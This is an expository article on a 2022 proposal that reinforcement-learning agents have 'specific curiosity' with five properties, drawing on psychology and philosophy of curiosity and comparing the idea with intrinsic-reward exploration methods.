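# Specific curiosity for machines: the five properties proposed by Ady, Shariff, Günther and Pilarski

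## What specific curiosity is

Specific curiosity is the desire to learn one particular thing, as when someone says "I am curious to know X". In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) argued that machines would learn better with this kind of curiosity and that research on curious machines has mostly neglected it. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and philosophy, they proposed five properties for such machines: directedness towards inostensible referents (roughly, towards the answer to a question), cessation when satisfied, voluntary exposure, transience and coherent long-term learning.

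Ady and colleagues use the running example of a reader with a favourite bookshop. The reader takes a new book home, finishes it within a week, losing some sleep, and wants more. Rereading the last page or buying the same book again would be pointless, so the reader walks back to the shop for another one. The shop is a reliable place to find new questions, though it doesn't have the answer to any question the reader has at that moment. The reader is drawn to particular answers until they have them, and also grows fonder of the place where the questions come from. Ady and colleagues hold that learners built in the usual way, around a self-generated signal called intrinsic reward, would not show this whole pattern.

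Nadia Ady, Roshan Shariff, Johannes Günther and Patrick Pilarski wrote the paper at the University of Alberta in Edmonton; Günther also worked at Sony AI and Pilarski at DeepMind. In May 2022 they posted a short conference version, *Prototyping three key properties of specific curiosity in computational reinforcement learning*, which covers directedness, cessation and voluntary exposure. The full paper followed in December 2022, and they submitted it to the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research. It also makes up two chapters of Ady's doctoral thesis, *Specific Machine Curiosity* (2023). There, Ady listed the paper as "under review" and took responsibility for all of the work, with Pilarski as supervisor.

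Ady has since studied how other AI researchers borrow from psychology. By August 2023, she and the social researcher Faun Rice had interviewed 22 of them, about half in computational creativity, according to AIhub's *Researching interdisciplinary methods in computational creativity* (2023).

### From exploration to the information gap

The word "specific" goes back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who worked on curiosity from the late 1940s until his death in 1976. Berlyne was struck by how much animals explore for no obvious gain. According to *Knowledge and surprise*, a University of Oxford lecture handout, he noted that play and exploration appear too early in life to be explained by an association with other basic needs. In 1960 he distinguished specific exploration from diversive exploration. Specific exploration aims at learning something in particular, as when a child shakes a wrapped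 box to find out what is inside. Diversive exploration aims at relief from boredom or at more stimulation, as when a child wanders around the house on a wet afternoon.

Berlyne suspected that diversive exploration had little to do with curiosity. Later writers used the word for both the diversive and specific kinds, so the adjective in "specific curiosity" is needed to distinguish them. Ady and colleagues consider only specific curiosity, and only as a temporary state rather than a lasting trait.

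The best-known theory of that condition comes from Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*. He proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap in their knowledge or understanding, and that they feel the gap as a kind of deprivation. Marvin and Shohamy (2016) trace the idea back to William James, who wrote in 1890 of "an inconsistency or a gap" in knowledge, and Ady and colleagues find a version in Berlyne too. Marvin and Shohamy credit Loewenstein with a more concrete account of why information has value to the person who lacks it.

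But the word "gap" gives a programmer little guidance, because a machine can't store an absence in memory and act on it. In 2019 the psychologist Reinhard Pekrun also extended the term to include the unspecified knowledge that aimless exploration might bring, which removes the distinction Berlyne drew. Ady and colleagues do not adopt this extension and look for a narrower concept.

### Known unknowns

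Ady and colleagues draw on the work of the philosopher Ilhan Inan. In *The Philosophy of Curiosity* (2012), Inan built a theory on our ability to refer to things we do not know. He explained in *Curiosity and Ignorance* (2016) that a term is inostensible for a speaker who does not know what it refers to. For example, Sherlock Holmes examines Smith's body, concludes that one person killed him, and can now form the concept "the murderer of Smith" without knowing who that is. The concept is inostensible for Holmes until he finds out who its referent, the murderer, is, and then it becomes ostensible. Ady and colleagues describe an inostensible concept as a "known unknown", and on their account every instance of specific curiosity centres on exactly one.

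Ady and colleagues take their example from a Father Brown story by G. K. Chesterton, in which a room looks neat and ordinary except for a splash of dark fluid on one white-papered wall. A reader who wonders about it has the concept "how dark fluid ended up on the wall". The reader doesn't know the explanation but can build the concept from things they do know, namely what fluids and walls are and what it is for something to end up somewhere. Ady and colleagues cite the philosopher Dennis Whitcomb, who holds that a curious person must conceive of everything the question is about but need not conceive of what would satisfy the curiosity. This helps with the old puzzle of how anyone can look for something they don't yet know.

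The concept also sets conditions that an answer has to meet, since any story that leaves out the fluid or the wall answers a different question. These conditions let a learner plan. It can read on or ask someone who has already read the book, and quite different sights and sounds could settle the same question.

How much guidance the concept gives is disputed. In *Curiosity about Curiosity*, Šuster doubted that Inan's theory could handle "why" questions. He objected that one can always coin a phrase like "the reason for X", but that this amounts to opening an empty file. In *Afterthoughts on Critiques to The Philosophy of Curiosity*, Inan (2016) admitted that he had left curiosity about reasons and causes unanalysed because it was too hard. He still insisted that a being must have the notions of cause and reason before it can wonder why anything happened.

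Šuster's objection is a bigger problem for Ady and colleagues than for Inan, because they want the concept to guide a search. It probably can for a stain in a detective story, because the known parts narrow the possibilities a good deal. Šuster's own example is much harder. In Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice*, scientists pick up what may be a message from space and spend most of two years working out what to ask about it. Inan answers that people who cannot say at all what they are seeking are perplexed rather than curious, though he thinks trained scientists could form some usable term, such as "the cause of the signal". This answer is consistent, but it places the stage of inquiry in which people look for the right question partly outside the theory, and so partly outside what Ady and colleagues set out to build.

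### Where curiosity starts and where it ends

The distinction Ady and colleagues rely on most is between curiosity-inducing and curiosity-satisfying situations. In the first, the learner notices a particular unknown and becomes curious about it. In the second, the learner finds out what it wanted to know. The sentence about the splash induces curiosity, and a waiter satisfies it on the next page by mentioning two clergymen who threw soup at the wall.

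The satisfaction depends on the reader's trust in the waiter. Inan's condition is that the curious person gains an experience they believe is enough to know the thing in question, so a convincing lie would presumably end the curiosity as well as the truth would. The learner's own judgment also helps reconcile the two theories. For Inan, ostensibility comes in degrees and grows with one's experience of the thing, whereas Ady and colleagues treat curiosity as either on or off. It turns off when the learner judges that it knows enough.

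The two situations must differ because if the first already contained the answer, the learner would have no known unknown and curiosity would never start. Some researchers nonetheless conflate the two. Ady and colleagues cite a 1957 paper by William Dember and Robert Earl that uses "goal stimuli" for both, and a 2020 paper by Rachit Dubey and Thomas Griffiths that counts a trivia question and its answer as a single stimulus. This makes it unclear whether the learner wants an answer, like the reader in the middle of a chapter, or a new question, like the reader on the way to the bookshop.

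Ady and colleagues test the distinction on a case where it seems to fail. A customer in the bookshop shifts their weight and hears the floorboard make a peculiar noise. Curious whether the shift caused it, they step on the same spot again and hear the same noise. The event that answered the question seems identical to the one that raised it. Ady and colleagues reply that the customer could not tell from the first noise what caused it. The customer finds out by deliberately repeating the step and getting a consistent result, so the last creak satisfies curiosity only because of the creaks before it. Ady and colleagues therefore speak of "situations" rather than single observations, using the word for the moment of the final observation while allowing for the earlier ones.

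The reply works, but it shows that two situations can differ in what the learner has already observed, even if the place and the sound are the same. A machine that registered only its present input could not tell the creak that raises the question from the creak that answers it, so it would need some memory of what it had tried. In the thesis, Ady added that the two situations can differ by as little as a tiny eye movement.

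Theories disagree about what triggers curiosity. Berlyne proposed that it arises from conflict, when an observation prompts two or more incompatible responses and the brain lacks the information to choose between them. For Inan, people must be both aware of their ignorance and interested in the subject. In his example, many readers of a newspaper headline about an investigation into the head of UEFA, European football's governing body, will realise that they don't know who that is, but those with no interest in the politics of sport won't become curious. Nick Chater and Loewenstein proposed in 2016 that curiosity arises when people meet information they cannot make sense of, or learn of a possible way to make sense of information they already have. Pekrun requires that people feel they will be able to close a gap in their knowledge and have an urge to close it, but this doesn't explain when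 the urge arises.

These accounts differ on some cases. For example, a fascinating question that someone believes nobody can answer would arouse their curiosity if interest is enough, but not if Pekrun is right. Ady and colleagues do not take a side, and say that researchers do not yet know what determines when curiosity begins. Their proposal does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what curiosity does once it has begun. However, it offers no general method for starting curiosity, and the grid world in which they test their agent has curiosity-inducing locations built in.

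### Curiosity without language

Inan ties curiosity closely to language. Ady and colleagues report that he argued in the 2012 book that animals and pre-language children have only instinctual "novelty seeking, sensation seeking, or exploratory behavior", but they disagree. They use the word "question" loosely, for the feeling of recognising an unknown, and suggest that this feeling can come before words or without them. They add that scientists still understand very little about the concepts of children who cannot speak, and that it would be hasty to conclude that concepts do not exist because nobody communicates them to us.

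This reply shifts the burden of proof more than it settles the question, but Inan's later essays reduce the disagreement. In *Curiosity and Ignorance* he imagines a caveman without language who has lost his axe. The caveman can represent the axe and locations, and may be able to combine them into something like "the location of Axe". That could irritate him enough to make him look for it, even if he never reflects on his own ignorance. Inan writes that some might call this "proto-curiosity", and that animals and infants may have it too. He does not extend this to curiosity about reasons and causes. He finds it extremely implausible that a dog could be curious about why its owner treats it badly, or an infant about why its mother's milk tastes different today. They may be surprised or perplexed, but Inan does not consider either to be curiosity.

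The psychologist Lisa Feigenson takes the opposite view of infants. She reports that when events contradict what babies expect, they look longer, learn more and begin to explore, and she argues that a desire to explain guides this exploration. Longer looking fits mere surprise about as well as it fits curiosity. Exploration aimed at an explanation would be much harder for Inan to accommodate, and Inan and Feigenson disagree about whether infants explore for that reason. For a machine, the lost axe example may be enough. The machine must have something that represents the unknown and a motive to find it, and neither has to be a sentence.

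### Reinforcement learning in brief

Ady and colleagues build their curious machine with reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which actions to prefer. At each time step the agent observes something about its current situation, or state, takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. It tries to maximise the return, which is the total of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$ The discount rate $\gamma$ is at least 0 and below 1; at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.81. A value function $v_\pi(s)$ gives the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows its policy $\pi$, its rule for choosing actions. The agent has to estimate these values from experience. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, when it moves from state $S_t$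 to state $S_{t+1}$, it shifts its old estimate $V(S_t)$ a small fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new one, $R_{t+1} + \gamma V(S_{t+1})$. The estimates serve as the agent's preferences, so a machine would learn to prefer the bookshop through a rise in its estimate for the shop.

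## The five properties and the evidence for them

Directedness, cessation and transience describe a single episode of curiosity, which moves the learner to act and ends with an answer or a distraction. Voluntary exposure and coherent long-term learning describe how episodes accumulate over a lifetime. Ady and colleagues chose the five properties because they expect each to help a learner, so the case for each includes an argument about machines as well as findings about people, though the evidence is uneven across the five.

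### Directedness towards inostensible referents

Once specific curiosity begins, the learner is motivated to satisfy it by taking actions to find the inostensible referent, such as the story behind the stain on the wall.

Psychologists usually study this with trivia tasks. In the studies that Ady and colleagues review, participants could get the answer to a question by spending a token, breaking the seal on an envelope, or pressing a key to wait instead of skipping ahead. Curious participants generally did so. In a 2015 study by Baranes and co-authors, the answer appeared on its own after a delay, and curious participants moved their eyes in advance to where it would appear.

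Dubey and co-authors manipulated curiosity by showing people questions with many or few up-votes. People reported more curiosity about the answers to popular questions and were more likely to reveal them. Part of the effect came from people inferring that these answers would be useful, which gives even someone who isn't curious a reason to look.

Evan Polman of the University of Wisconsin-Madison tested a longer route. According to The Badger Herald, signs in a university building already encouraged students to take the stairs, and a student in Polman's class suggested adding jokes with the punchlines in the stairwell. The class chose trivia questions with several answers instead, so that people would keep climbing. Sensors first recorded nine days of ordinary traffic. Sonima reported that stair use then rose by 9.8% in two weeks. This was one of four experiments that Polman presented in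 2016. Polman, Ruttan and Peck later published this line of work in *Using curiosity to incentivize the choice of 'should' options* (2022). Medical Xpress (2016) quoted Polman as saying that people "will go to great lengths" to close a curiosity gap, though this experiment only tested whether they would climb stairs.

The bigger limitation is that the sign told people where to find the answer. In nearly all of these studies, the experimenter supplies the question and the way to answer it, and participants only have to decide whether the answer is worth the effort. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly studied whether curious people devise and adapt their own complex plans. Yet this is the ability they most want for machines. A machine looking for an answer can't already have it in its model of the world, so it has to guess how to find it and revise the plan as it goes.

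### Cessation when satisfied

An instance of curiosity ends as soon as the learner finds out what it wanted to know, and the learner stops seeking observations that would answer the same question. Material rewards differ because they can motivate the same action repeatedly. An animal will press a lever again and again for the same food, but a reader doesn't go back to the page that names the murderer to find out who did it.

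Many theories of curiosity assume that it stops once satisfied, but few researchers have checked. Ady and colleagues single out an experiment by Wiggin and co-authors (2019), in which everyone saw a blurred picture and one group then saw the clear version. The group that saw only the blurred picture scored higher on a ten-item questionnaire about their current curiosity. This difference in self-reports doesn't show that curiosity stopped immediately or completely in the other group.

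Using brain scans, Jepma and co-authors (2012) found more activity in the striatum and hippocampus when a clear picture matched the preceding blurred one than when it was unrelated. Earlier research had linked the striatum to pain relief and reward, and the hippocampus to memory. The findings suggest that answers matter to people, but not that people stop wanting an answer once they have it.

Better evidence comes from a study that Ady and colleagues cite for a different purpose. In *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021) gave people a series of picture puzzles and then offered them the solution to the last one. In the first experiment, 93% of those who had failed the last puzzle clicked at least once to see the solution. Those who had solved it showed little interest, although they had been working on the same puzzle shortly before.

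In an apparent counterexample, Fastrich and Murayama (2018) found that people who had been curious about one answer in a sequence of trivia questions were more likely to be curious about the next, whether or not they had seen the first answer. They concluded that curiosity can persist after its question is answered and carry over to the next one. Ady and colleagues reply that curiosity about the next question is a new instance, because each instance has its own question, and that people probably stay physiologically "ready" for curiosity for a while.

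The reply is consistent, but it makes cessation much harder to refute. If a new question always means a new instance of curiosity, no finding about the next question can count against cessation. Only evidence that people keep seeking an answer they already have could count against it.

That narrow claim is probably enough for a programmer, who needs the machine to drop one target so that it can take up another. Ady and colleagues add that the amount of evidence a learner needs depends on the question. A learner needs several trials for the creaking floorboard but only one reading to learn who the murderer is. They expect the next curious machines to be much less flexible than people in judging when they have enough evidence.

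### Transience

An instance of curiosity also ends when something distracts the learner. Ady and colleagues adapt an example from Loewenstein. A customer waiting to pay for a book becomes intensely curious about a film star's family troubles, which are widely reported in the magazines by the till, but has almost forgotten them after leaving the shop.

The main experiment is again by Golman and colleagues, who recruited people online for two sessions on consecutive days. On the first day participants attempted five puzzles, and anyone who failed the last one lost any chance of a $2 bonus. Of the 157 people who completed both sessions, 108 failed it. The researchers offered the solution to 55 of them immediately and to the other 53 a day later. Anyone who clicked "YES" got a message to click again, and the solution appeared only after the fifth click. Nobody had told them how many clicks it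 would take.

Among those who got the offer immediately, 98.2% clicked at least once and 63.6% persisted until they saw the solution. Among those who got it a day later, the figures were 86.8% and 37.7%. In a second experiment, 398 people could find out their score on a test of recognising emotions in faces, and demand for the information was again higher when the offer came immediately.

Ady and colleagues call this only a partial demonstration, because the offer reminds participants of the puzzle. They think many participants' curiosity had ended and the reminder failed to revive it. The click counts give this reading limited support. After a day, only seven of the 53 refused to click at all, compared with one of the 55, and most of the others wanted the solution but would put up with less to get it. Their curiosity seems to have weakened rather than ended, and Golman and colleagues do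 treat curiosity as a matter of degree. Golman and colleagues also note that the puzzle may have mattered less after a day because people had got used to losing the bonus, though they consider distraction the likelier cause.

Other writers, including Engel (2015), describe curiosity that lasts for years. If transience is part of the definition, someone who works on one question for a decade presumably has many short episodes of curiosity, and something else must explain why they keep returning to the question. The lasting interests that Ady and colleagues discuss under coherent long-term learning could explain this.

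Ady and colleagues base their argument for machines on limited resources. A body can be in only one place, and pursuing an answer takes planning and attention, so it makes sense to commit to one goal at a time. The learner must still be able to break off for hunger or a loud noise that may mean danger. They add that some questions have no answer within reach. A learner that could stop only when satisfied might search forever for the nearest teapot orbiting Earth, because it would struggle to find out whether there is one.

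But a distraction helps with the teapot only if one occurs, so a machine with nothing else to attend to would also need a reason to give up. Elsewhere in the paper, Ady and colleagues count giving up after a reasonable time as part of transience, but they define it only in terms of attention.

### Voluntary exposure

Voluntary exposure is a preference for situations that induce curiosity and a tendency to seek them out in order to become curious. The bookshop reader shows it by walking back to the shop.

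Most of the evidence comes from what people buy. Ady and colleagues point out that puzzle games earned the second-highest revenue of any mobile game genre in the United States and Canada in 2021, and that mysteries have kept a steady share of entertainment in several countries. They also suggest that people learn what to seek out, since one person likes mathematical proofs and another likes crosswords. Sales figures can't show why people buy these things, though, and some may enjoy the feeling of competence more than the curiosity.

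In four experiments, however, most participants who had a choice declined to be made curious. *The Teasing Effect*, by Ruan, Hsee and Lu, studied the effect of creating an uncertainty and then resolving it. Chicago Booth describes two of the experiments. In one, some participants read that three types of mammals undergo menopause and were then told which: killer whales, pilot whales and humans. Others first had to try to name the three, and most spent 12 seconds in uncertainty before they got the answer. They liked the experience significantly more. But when a third group could choose, most went straight for the answer. In the other experiment, people looked at pictures of 24 cities. Those who guessed each city before seeing its name enjoyed themselves more, but most people who had a choice preferred to see the name immediately.

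Ruan and colleagues offered two explanations. Perhaps only a minority of people seek out uncertainty, or perhaps people seek it out when they control when they get the answer, as readers do by turning the page. Ady and colleagues doubt the first explanation because puzzles and mysteries sell so well, and think the second deserves more study. Watching their artificial agent learn led them to a third hypothesis, that people learn to seek out uncertainty by repeatedly becoming curious in similar situations, and that the laboratory task was too unfamiliar for this to have happened.

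Older work on mood fits this hypothesis fairly well. In *The pleasures of uncertainty*, Wilson (2005) reported experiments in which a pleasant event, such as unexpectedly being given a dollar coin, improved people's mood for longer when they couldn't easily make sense of it. People generally don't expect this effect, so they might have to learn it from experience. However, trivia questions are a familiar format. A better test would be to offer participants the same choice many times and see whether more of them come to prefer the question.

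### Is curiosity unpleasant?

Voluntary exposure is harder to explain if curiosity is unpleasant. Loewenstein thought that people seek information more to escape the discomfort of lacking it than for the pleasure of getting it. Silvia objected in 2006 that this was an old assumption with little evidence that Loewenstein's review had made popular.

People pay for information they can't use, and even accept pain or risk to get it. But they might do so to end a discomfort or because they look forward to the answer, and Murayama and co-authors still found these motives hard to separate in 2019. Brain scans don't separate them either, since activity in the striatum is consistent with both relief and reward.

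Ruan and colleagues argue that uncertainty makes people curious, which builds up the potential for a good experience that the answer then realises. But their participants rated the question and answer together, so they could have enjoyed the experience overall and still found the wait unpleasant. The review *Learning to Love Uncertainty* reports that people often try to avoid uncertainty, but that it can also focus their attention and make good feelings stronger and longer-lasting.

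Ady and colleagues suggest that how curiosity feels may vary between cultures and individuals, and they leave unpleasantness off their list. They want machines to seek out curiosity, other things being equal, because it should lead to useful learning and practice in solving problems. A machine that found curiosity only unpleasant would learn to avoid places that make it curious, such as a bookshop. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that this argument assumes the machine will be curious about questions worth answering.

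### Coherent long-term learning

In coherent long-term learning, specific curiosity works with other mechanisms of attention and value to steer the learner towards unknowns related to what it already knows. People face a vast number of unknowns at any moment and pursue very few of them. Wade and Kidd (2019) found that people's estimates of their own knowledge are good predictors of how curious they will be. In 2022, the philosopher Perry Zurn and co-authors criticised the usual picture of curiosity as a drive to acquire pieces of information and proposed a "connectional" account, in which curiosity builds connections between ideas. Ady and colleagues combine these two lines of work, reasoning that a learner who recognises that they already know something relevant is well placed to make the connection.

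Liquin, Callaway and Lombrozo, in *Quantifying Curiosity*, tested more precisely what makes one unknown more attractive than another. In their first experiment, 101 adults watched 50 digs in two gold mines. Each dig produced gold or rocks, and on 30% of digs a bandit stole the gold and left only rocks. After each outcome, participants rated from 0 to 100 how curious they were about whether the bandit had intervened. The researchers calculated how much the answer should teach someone about the mine:

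$$H(\theta \mid r_{1:t}) - \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} p(Z_t = z \mid r_{1:t})\, H(\theta \mid r_{1:t}, Z_t = z)$$

Here $\theta$ is the mine's chance of producing gold, $r_{1:t}$ is the sequence of outcomes so far, and $Z_t$ is 1 if the bandit intervened and 0 if he did not. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty, so the formula gives the expected drop in uncertainty about the mine. Suppose a mine produces rocks after a run of gold. If the bandit intervened, the mine may be as good as it seemed, but if he didn't, it is probably worse.

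This expected learning on its own accounted for 31% of the variation in curiosity, compared with 16% for uncertainty about the bandit and at most 15% for surprise. People were most curious about a small question when its answer was relevant to a larger one, which fits the connectional account. However, the study took only about eleven minutes, and Ady and colleagues' claim is about lifetimes.

To bridge that gap, Ady and colleagues turn to individual interest, a lasting tendency to return to some class of content, such as science or tennis. It consists of stored knowledge about the content and stored value for it. They hypothesise that curiosity and individual interest strengthen each other. Curiosity leads to knowledge, and Rotgans and Schmidt (2017) found that growing knowledge increases interest, though the effects were small.

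Curiosity may also increase value. In another experiment by Ruan and colleagues, some participants watched an animation that slowly drew a gift card out of an envelope, while others saw the whole card immediately. Those who waited to see that the card was for Target, an American retail chain, later had a more favourable attitude to the company. However, a favourable attitude to a shop is very different from a lasting interest in a subject. Interests, in turn, affect what people notice. For example, a researcher who studies curiosity will notice when a character in a novel says "No, I'm not curious", a line most readers will pay no attention to.

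It is hard to tell whether curiosity or learning comes first. Kidd (2018), in *Curiosity as Driver of Extreme Specialization in Humans*, noted that people are more curious about things they have already partly learned. Some of the learning that researchers credit to curiosity may therefore have been about to happen anyway, with curiosity as a by-product. In a reply, Elizabeth Bonawitz called this a chicken-and-egg problem and recommended studying it in early childhood and with computational models.

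People's estimates of their own knowledge also need checking. In three experiments, Recht, Li and colleagues (2025, *Adaptive curiosity about metacognitive ability*) found that people are curious about how well they judge their own performance. In some contexts, participants asked for more feedback when that judgement was likely to be inaccurate. A machine that chose its questions using an estimate of its own knowledge would presumably need to check that estimate too.

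The main benefit that Ady and colleagues expect for machines is specialisation. No learner can experience everything in a large world, and knowledge is more useful when it is well connected. When circumstances change, a surprising event also shows the learner where its old knowledge no longer holds. They add that a society of specialists knows more than a society of identical generalists, because discoveries can spread. On the Japanese islet of Koshima, researchers saw a macaque wash the sand off a potato, and nearly the whole colony took up the habit over the following years. This example shows how a useful discovery spreads, but it doesn't show that curiosity produced the discovery. Specialised knowledge also isn't always useful. Kidd asks, for example, why some people feel compelled to learn all about fictional worlds like that of Harry Potter.

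### What the list leaves out

Loewenstein also associated curiosity with intensity, impulsiveness and disappointment when the answer arrives. Ady and colleagues mention these features but leave them out because they selected properties that are valuable to a learner. Their list is therefore closer to a design specification than to a full description of human curiosity. Disappointment could still matter for the design, since a learner regularly disappointed by answers might stop looking for questions.

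In the thesis, Ady compared the five properties with a list that Zurn published in 2019. She matched directedness with two items on the list, working at the limits of knowledge and paying meticulous attention. She thought coherent long-term learning might lead a learner to let new questions grow out of old ones, follow "rabbit trails" and perhaps take an interest in useless oddities. She did not match any property with Zurn's idea that curiosity supports a network of collective inquiry.

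Ady was also unsure whether "childlike playfulness" would arise from the five properties. It may deserve to be a separate property, because a 2021 study of people's beliefs about curiosity by Aslan and co-authors also identified a "child-like nature". Play often isn't motivated by a particular question, which may be why it is hard to fit into an account of specific curiosity.

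## How specific curiosity differs from intrinsic reward

Most researchers who want a curious machine give it an extra source of reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward comes from the environment, like points in a game, and the designer of the agent has to take it as it is. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own algorithm, which calculates it at every step from something like the novelty of the current state or the size of the agent's last prediction error. The designer either adds this signal to the environment's reward, as in (a), or uses it alone, as in (b). The agent then maximises the discounted sum in the usual way:

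$$\text{(a)}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left(R_{t+k+1}+R^I_{t+k+1}\right) \qquad\qquad \text{(b)}\ \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R^I_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R$ is the environment's reward, $R^I$ is the intrinsic reward and $\gamma$ is the discount rate.

Intrinsic reward helps most when the environment rarely provides reward. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the first reward is a key that the player can reach only by a precise path along ladders and ropes and over a skull. In a University of Oxford lecture handout, the philosopher Jennifer Nagel cites an estimate that random play reaches the key once in 500,000 attempts. In 2016, Marc Bellemare and co-authors used an intrinsic reward to set record scores in the game.

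### An agent that earns reward for rereading

In a simple version of the bonus, an agent earns $1/\sqrt{n}$ when it enters a state for the $n$th time. Suppose each page of a detective story is a state. The agent earns 1 the first time it reads the page where the murderer is named, 0.71 the second time and 0.58 the third. At a discount rate of 0.9, three readings in a row give a discounted total of $1 + 0.9 \times 0.71 + 0.81 \times 0.58$, or about 2.10, and just over half of that comes from rereading. The agent still earns 0.1 for the hundredth reading, although a curious reader would have stopped after the first.

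Designers want some of this repetition, and Ady and colleagues concede that it has two benefits. Many environments are partly random, so an agent has to visit a state several times to estimate what usually happens there. Repetition can also keep an agent at the edge of what it has explored. Many agents occasionally take a random action, which is more likely to lead somewhere new from a rarely visited state than from one surrounded by familiar states.

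### Four objections

But the agent can lose that edge. If it explores half of one aisle in the bookshop, then wanders into another and uses up most of the bonus there, it may never return to the unexplored half of the first aisle, because the shelves on the way back have little bonus left. Adrien Ecoffet and co-authors named this problem detachment. Ady and colleagues reply that a learner with specific curiosity doesn't try to cover the whole edge, so it loses nothing by leaving part of it. This mostly changes the goal rather than solving the problem, since a designer who needs complete coverage would still have to prevent detachment, and specific curiosity would not help.

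Intrinsic reward is also reactive, because an agent must see a state before it can receive a reward for it. By then the state is no longer new, so the agent learns to value that state, although the aim was for it to value novelty. In the example, an unread page would earn 1 and the familiar page only 0.71. But if the agent's estimates all start at zero, it will prefer the familiar page until a random action turns to the next one.

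Planning reduces this problem. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) simulates agents that use a learned model of the environment to estimate the value of actions they have never tried, so they can seek out states they have not visited. However, the model in these simulations includes the number of possible states from the start, and a learner in a large world would not have this information.

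A bonus that shrinks with each visit is also suited only to a world that stays the same. Once an agent has used up the bonus for the bookshop, it has no reason to go back when new books arrive. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that one of the earliest intrinsic rewards, in Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, avoids this problem because the bonus for a state grows with the time since the last visit. Dyna-Q+ needs a model of its environment, which is very hard to build for large and complex worlds. Specific curiosity has the same difficulty, since a learner that plans how to find an answer also needs a model. Ady and colleagues treat this as a problem that curiosity researchers will have to overcome.

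Their deepest objection is that reinforcement learning relies on states that repeat, while a curious learner wants to change its knowledge state (what it knows) and doesn't return to earlier ones. A rat can learn that pressing a lever produces chocolate when a light is on because the light comes on repeatedly. But even forgetting the murderer's name would not return the reader to their exact earlier knowledge state. Repeatable features of the environment still matter, since a shelf labelled "Mysteries" is a good sign of where to find new questions.

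The formula doesn't require an agent to reread. A designer could set $R^I$ to 1 when the agent finds the answer to its current question and to 0 on every later visit. The value of a page would then depend on which question the agent was trying to answer, so the agent would have to include its own knowledge in its state. But such states would almost never repeat, so the agent would have little chance to learn their values by trial and error. The objections therefore apply more strongly to bonuses for visiting places than to intrinsic reward in general.

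Ady and colleagues say that the two approaches seem to serve different purposes. They think specific curiosity may suit very large environments, where there is far more novelty than a learner can pursue and it has to be selective.

### The Curiosity Bandits

Ady came to this view after several years of comparing intrinsic rewards. Her comparisons began in 2016 and used test problems she called Curiosity Bandits. A bandit problem has a single state and several actions, like a row of slot machines. In her first study, one action gave a random reward between −1 and 1, another always gave 0, and a third gave a reward that rose and fell slowly as a sine wave. All three averaged 0 in the long run. She kept the agent's learning algorithm the same while changing the intrinsic reward.

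The agent's behaviour varied greatly with the reward. When rewarded for the absolute size of its prediction errors, it kept choosing the random action, which it could never learn to predict. When rewarded for signed error, and so only for better-than-expected outcomes, it chose the sine wave near its peaks and the constant action near its troughs. Rewarding learning progress, the recent fall in error, is meant to stop agents from chasing noise. Here it led the agent to favour the constant action, because its estimate for that action kept slowly approaching zero. A fourth reward, which compares recent errors with their usual spread, made the agent switch between the constant action and the sine wave in another pattern.

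*Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), a larger study with Linke and others, compared ten intrinsic rewards. In one of its problems, the agent had to predict several signals but could sample only one at a time. One signal was constant, one drifted, and others were noisy distractors. Ideally, the agent would soon concentrate on the drifting signal, because it was the only one the agent could keep learning about.

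How well each reward worked depended on the learner it was paired with. When the learners could adjust their own learning rates, a reward for how much their predictions' weights changed produced nearly ideal behaviour and the lowest final error, 0.108. A reward for squared error produced the highest, 0.292. A reward for learning progress needed careful tuning to work with fixed learning rates, and it didn't work with adjustable ones at any setting that the researchers tried.

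In her thesis, Ady explains how this led to the five properties. To design the comparisons, she returned to the psychology that had inspired the methods and found that their designers had used some parts of the theories and neglected others. Although the methods behaved differently, she also came to think they were more alike than different because they all used intrinsic reward.

The experiments prompted this conclusion but could not have tested it, because a bandit has only one state, so the agent has nowhere to return to and no route to plan. Ady notes that some kinds of curiosity may need environments with longer sequences of decisions. The larger study also found that some intrinsic rewards work well for their intended purpose. The argument for the properties therefore relies mainly on the literature about people.

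### Methods that already have some of the properties

Other researchers had already built parts of what Ady and colleagues want, often without calling it curiosity. An option, introduced by Sutton and co-authors in 1999, is a short-term policy with its own rule for stopping. An agent can follow an option to a goal and stop on arrival, which resembles directedness and cessation. It can also stop if it hasn't arrived within a reasonable time, which covers part of transience. The main gap is that most work on options uses only goals like those the agent has already encountered.

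The IMAGINE system, which Cédric Colas and co-authors described in 2020, partly fills this gap. It recombines parts of language to generate goals that the agent has never encountered. Ady and colleagues see this as a possible step towards building known unknowns out of familiar concepts, as a reader does with "how dark fluid ended up on the wall".

Two further methods address reactivity. Go-Explore returns the agent directly to a chosen state and explores from there, which also prevents detachment. Model-Based Active Exploration, by Pranav Shyam and co-authors, plans sequences of actions towards events the agent expects to be novel. Both direct exploration more than a simple bonus does, but towards new states in general rather than the answer to a question. Ady and colleagues also cite a 2020 finding by Niko Yasui that agents tended to explore much more effectively when the bonus went into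 their value function instead of their rewards.

Ady, Shariff, Günther and Pilarski find that computer scientists have shown interest in aspects of every property except coherent long-term learning. So the proposal is original mostly in combining the properties and in making the target of the search a known unknown.

### The case for intrinsic reward

Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which models based on intrinsic reward successfully described what curious participants did. If people explore as these models do, intrinsic reward would be a better account of human curiosity than Ady and colleagues allow. But the experiments support different rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress and empowerment (roughly, the number of predictable options a situation offers).

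Gruaz and colleagues suspect that the best reward depends on the environment and on what curiosity is for. To test this, they simulated agents with six intrinsic rewards in many artificial environments. Information gain was usually best for discovering every state and for building an accurate model, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly. A combination of the two came close to the best performance on all three measures.

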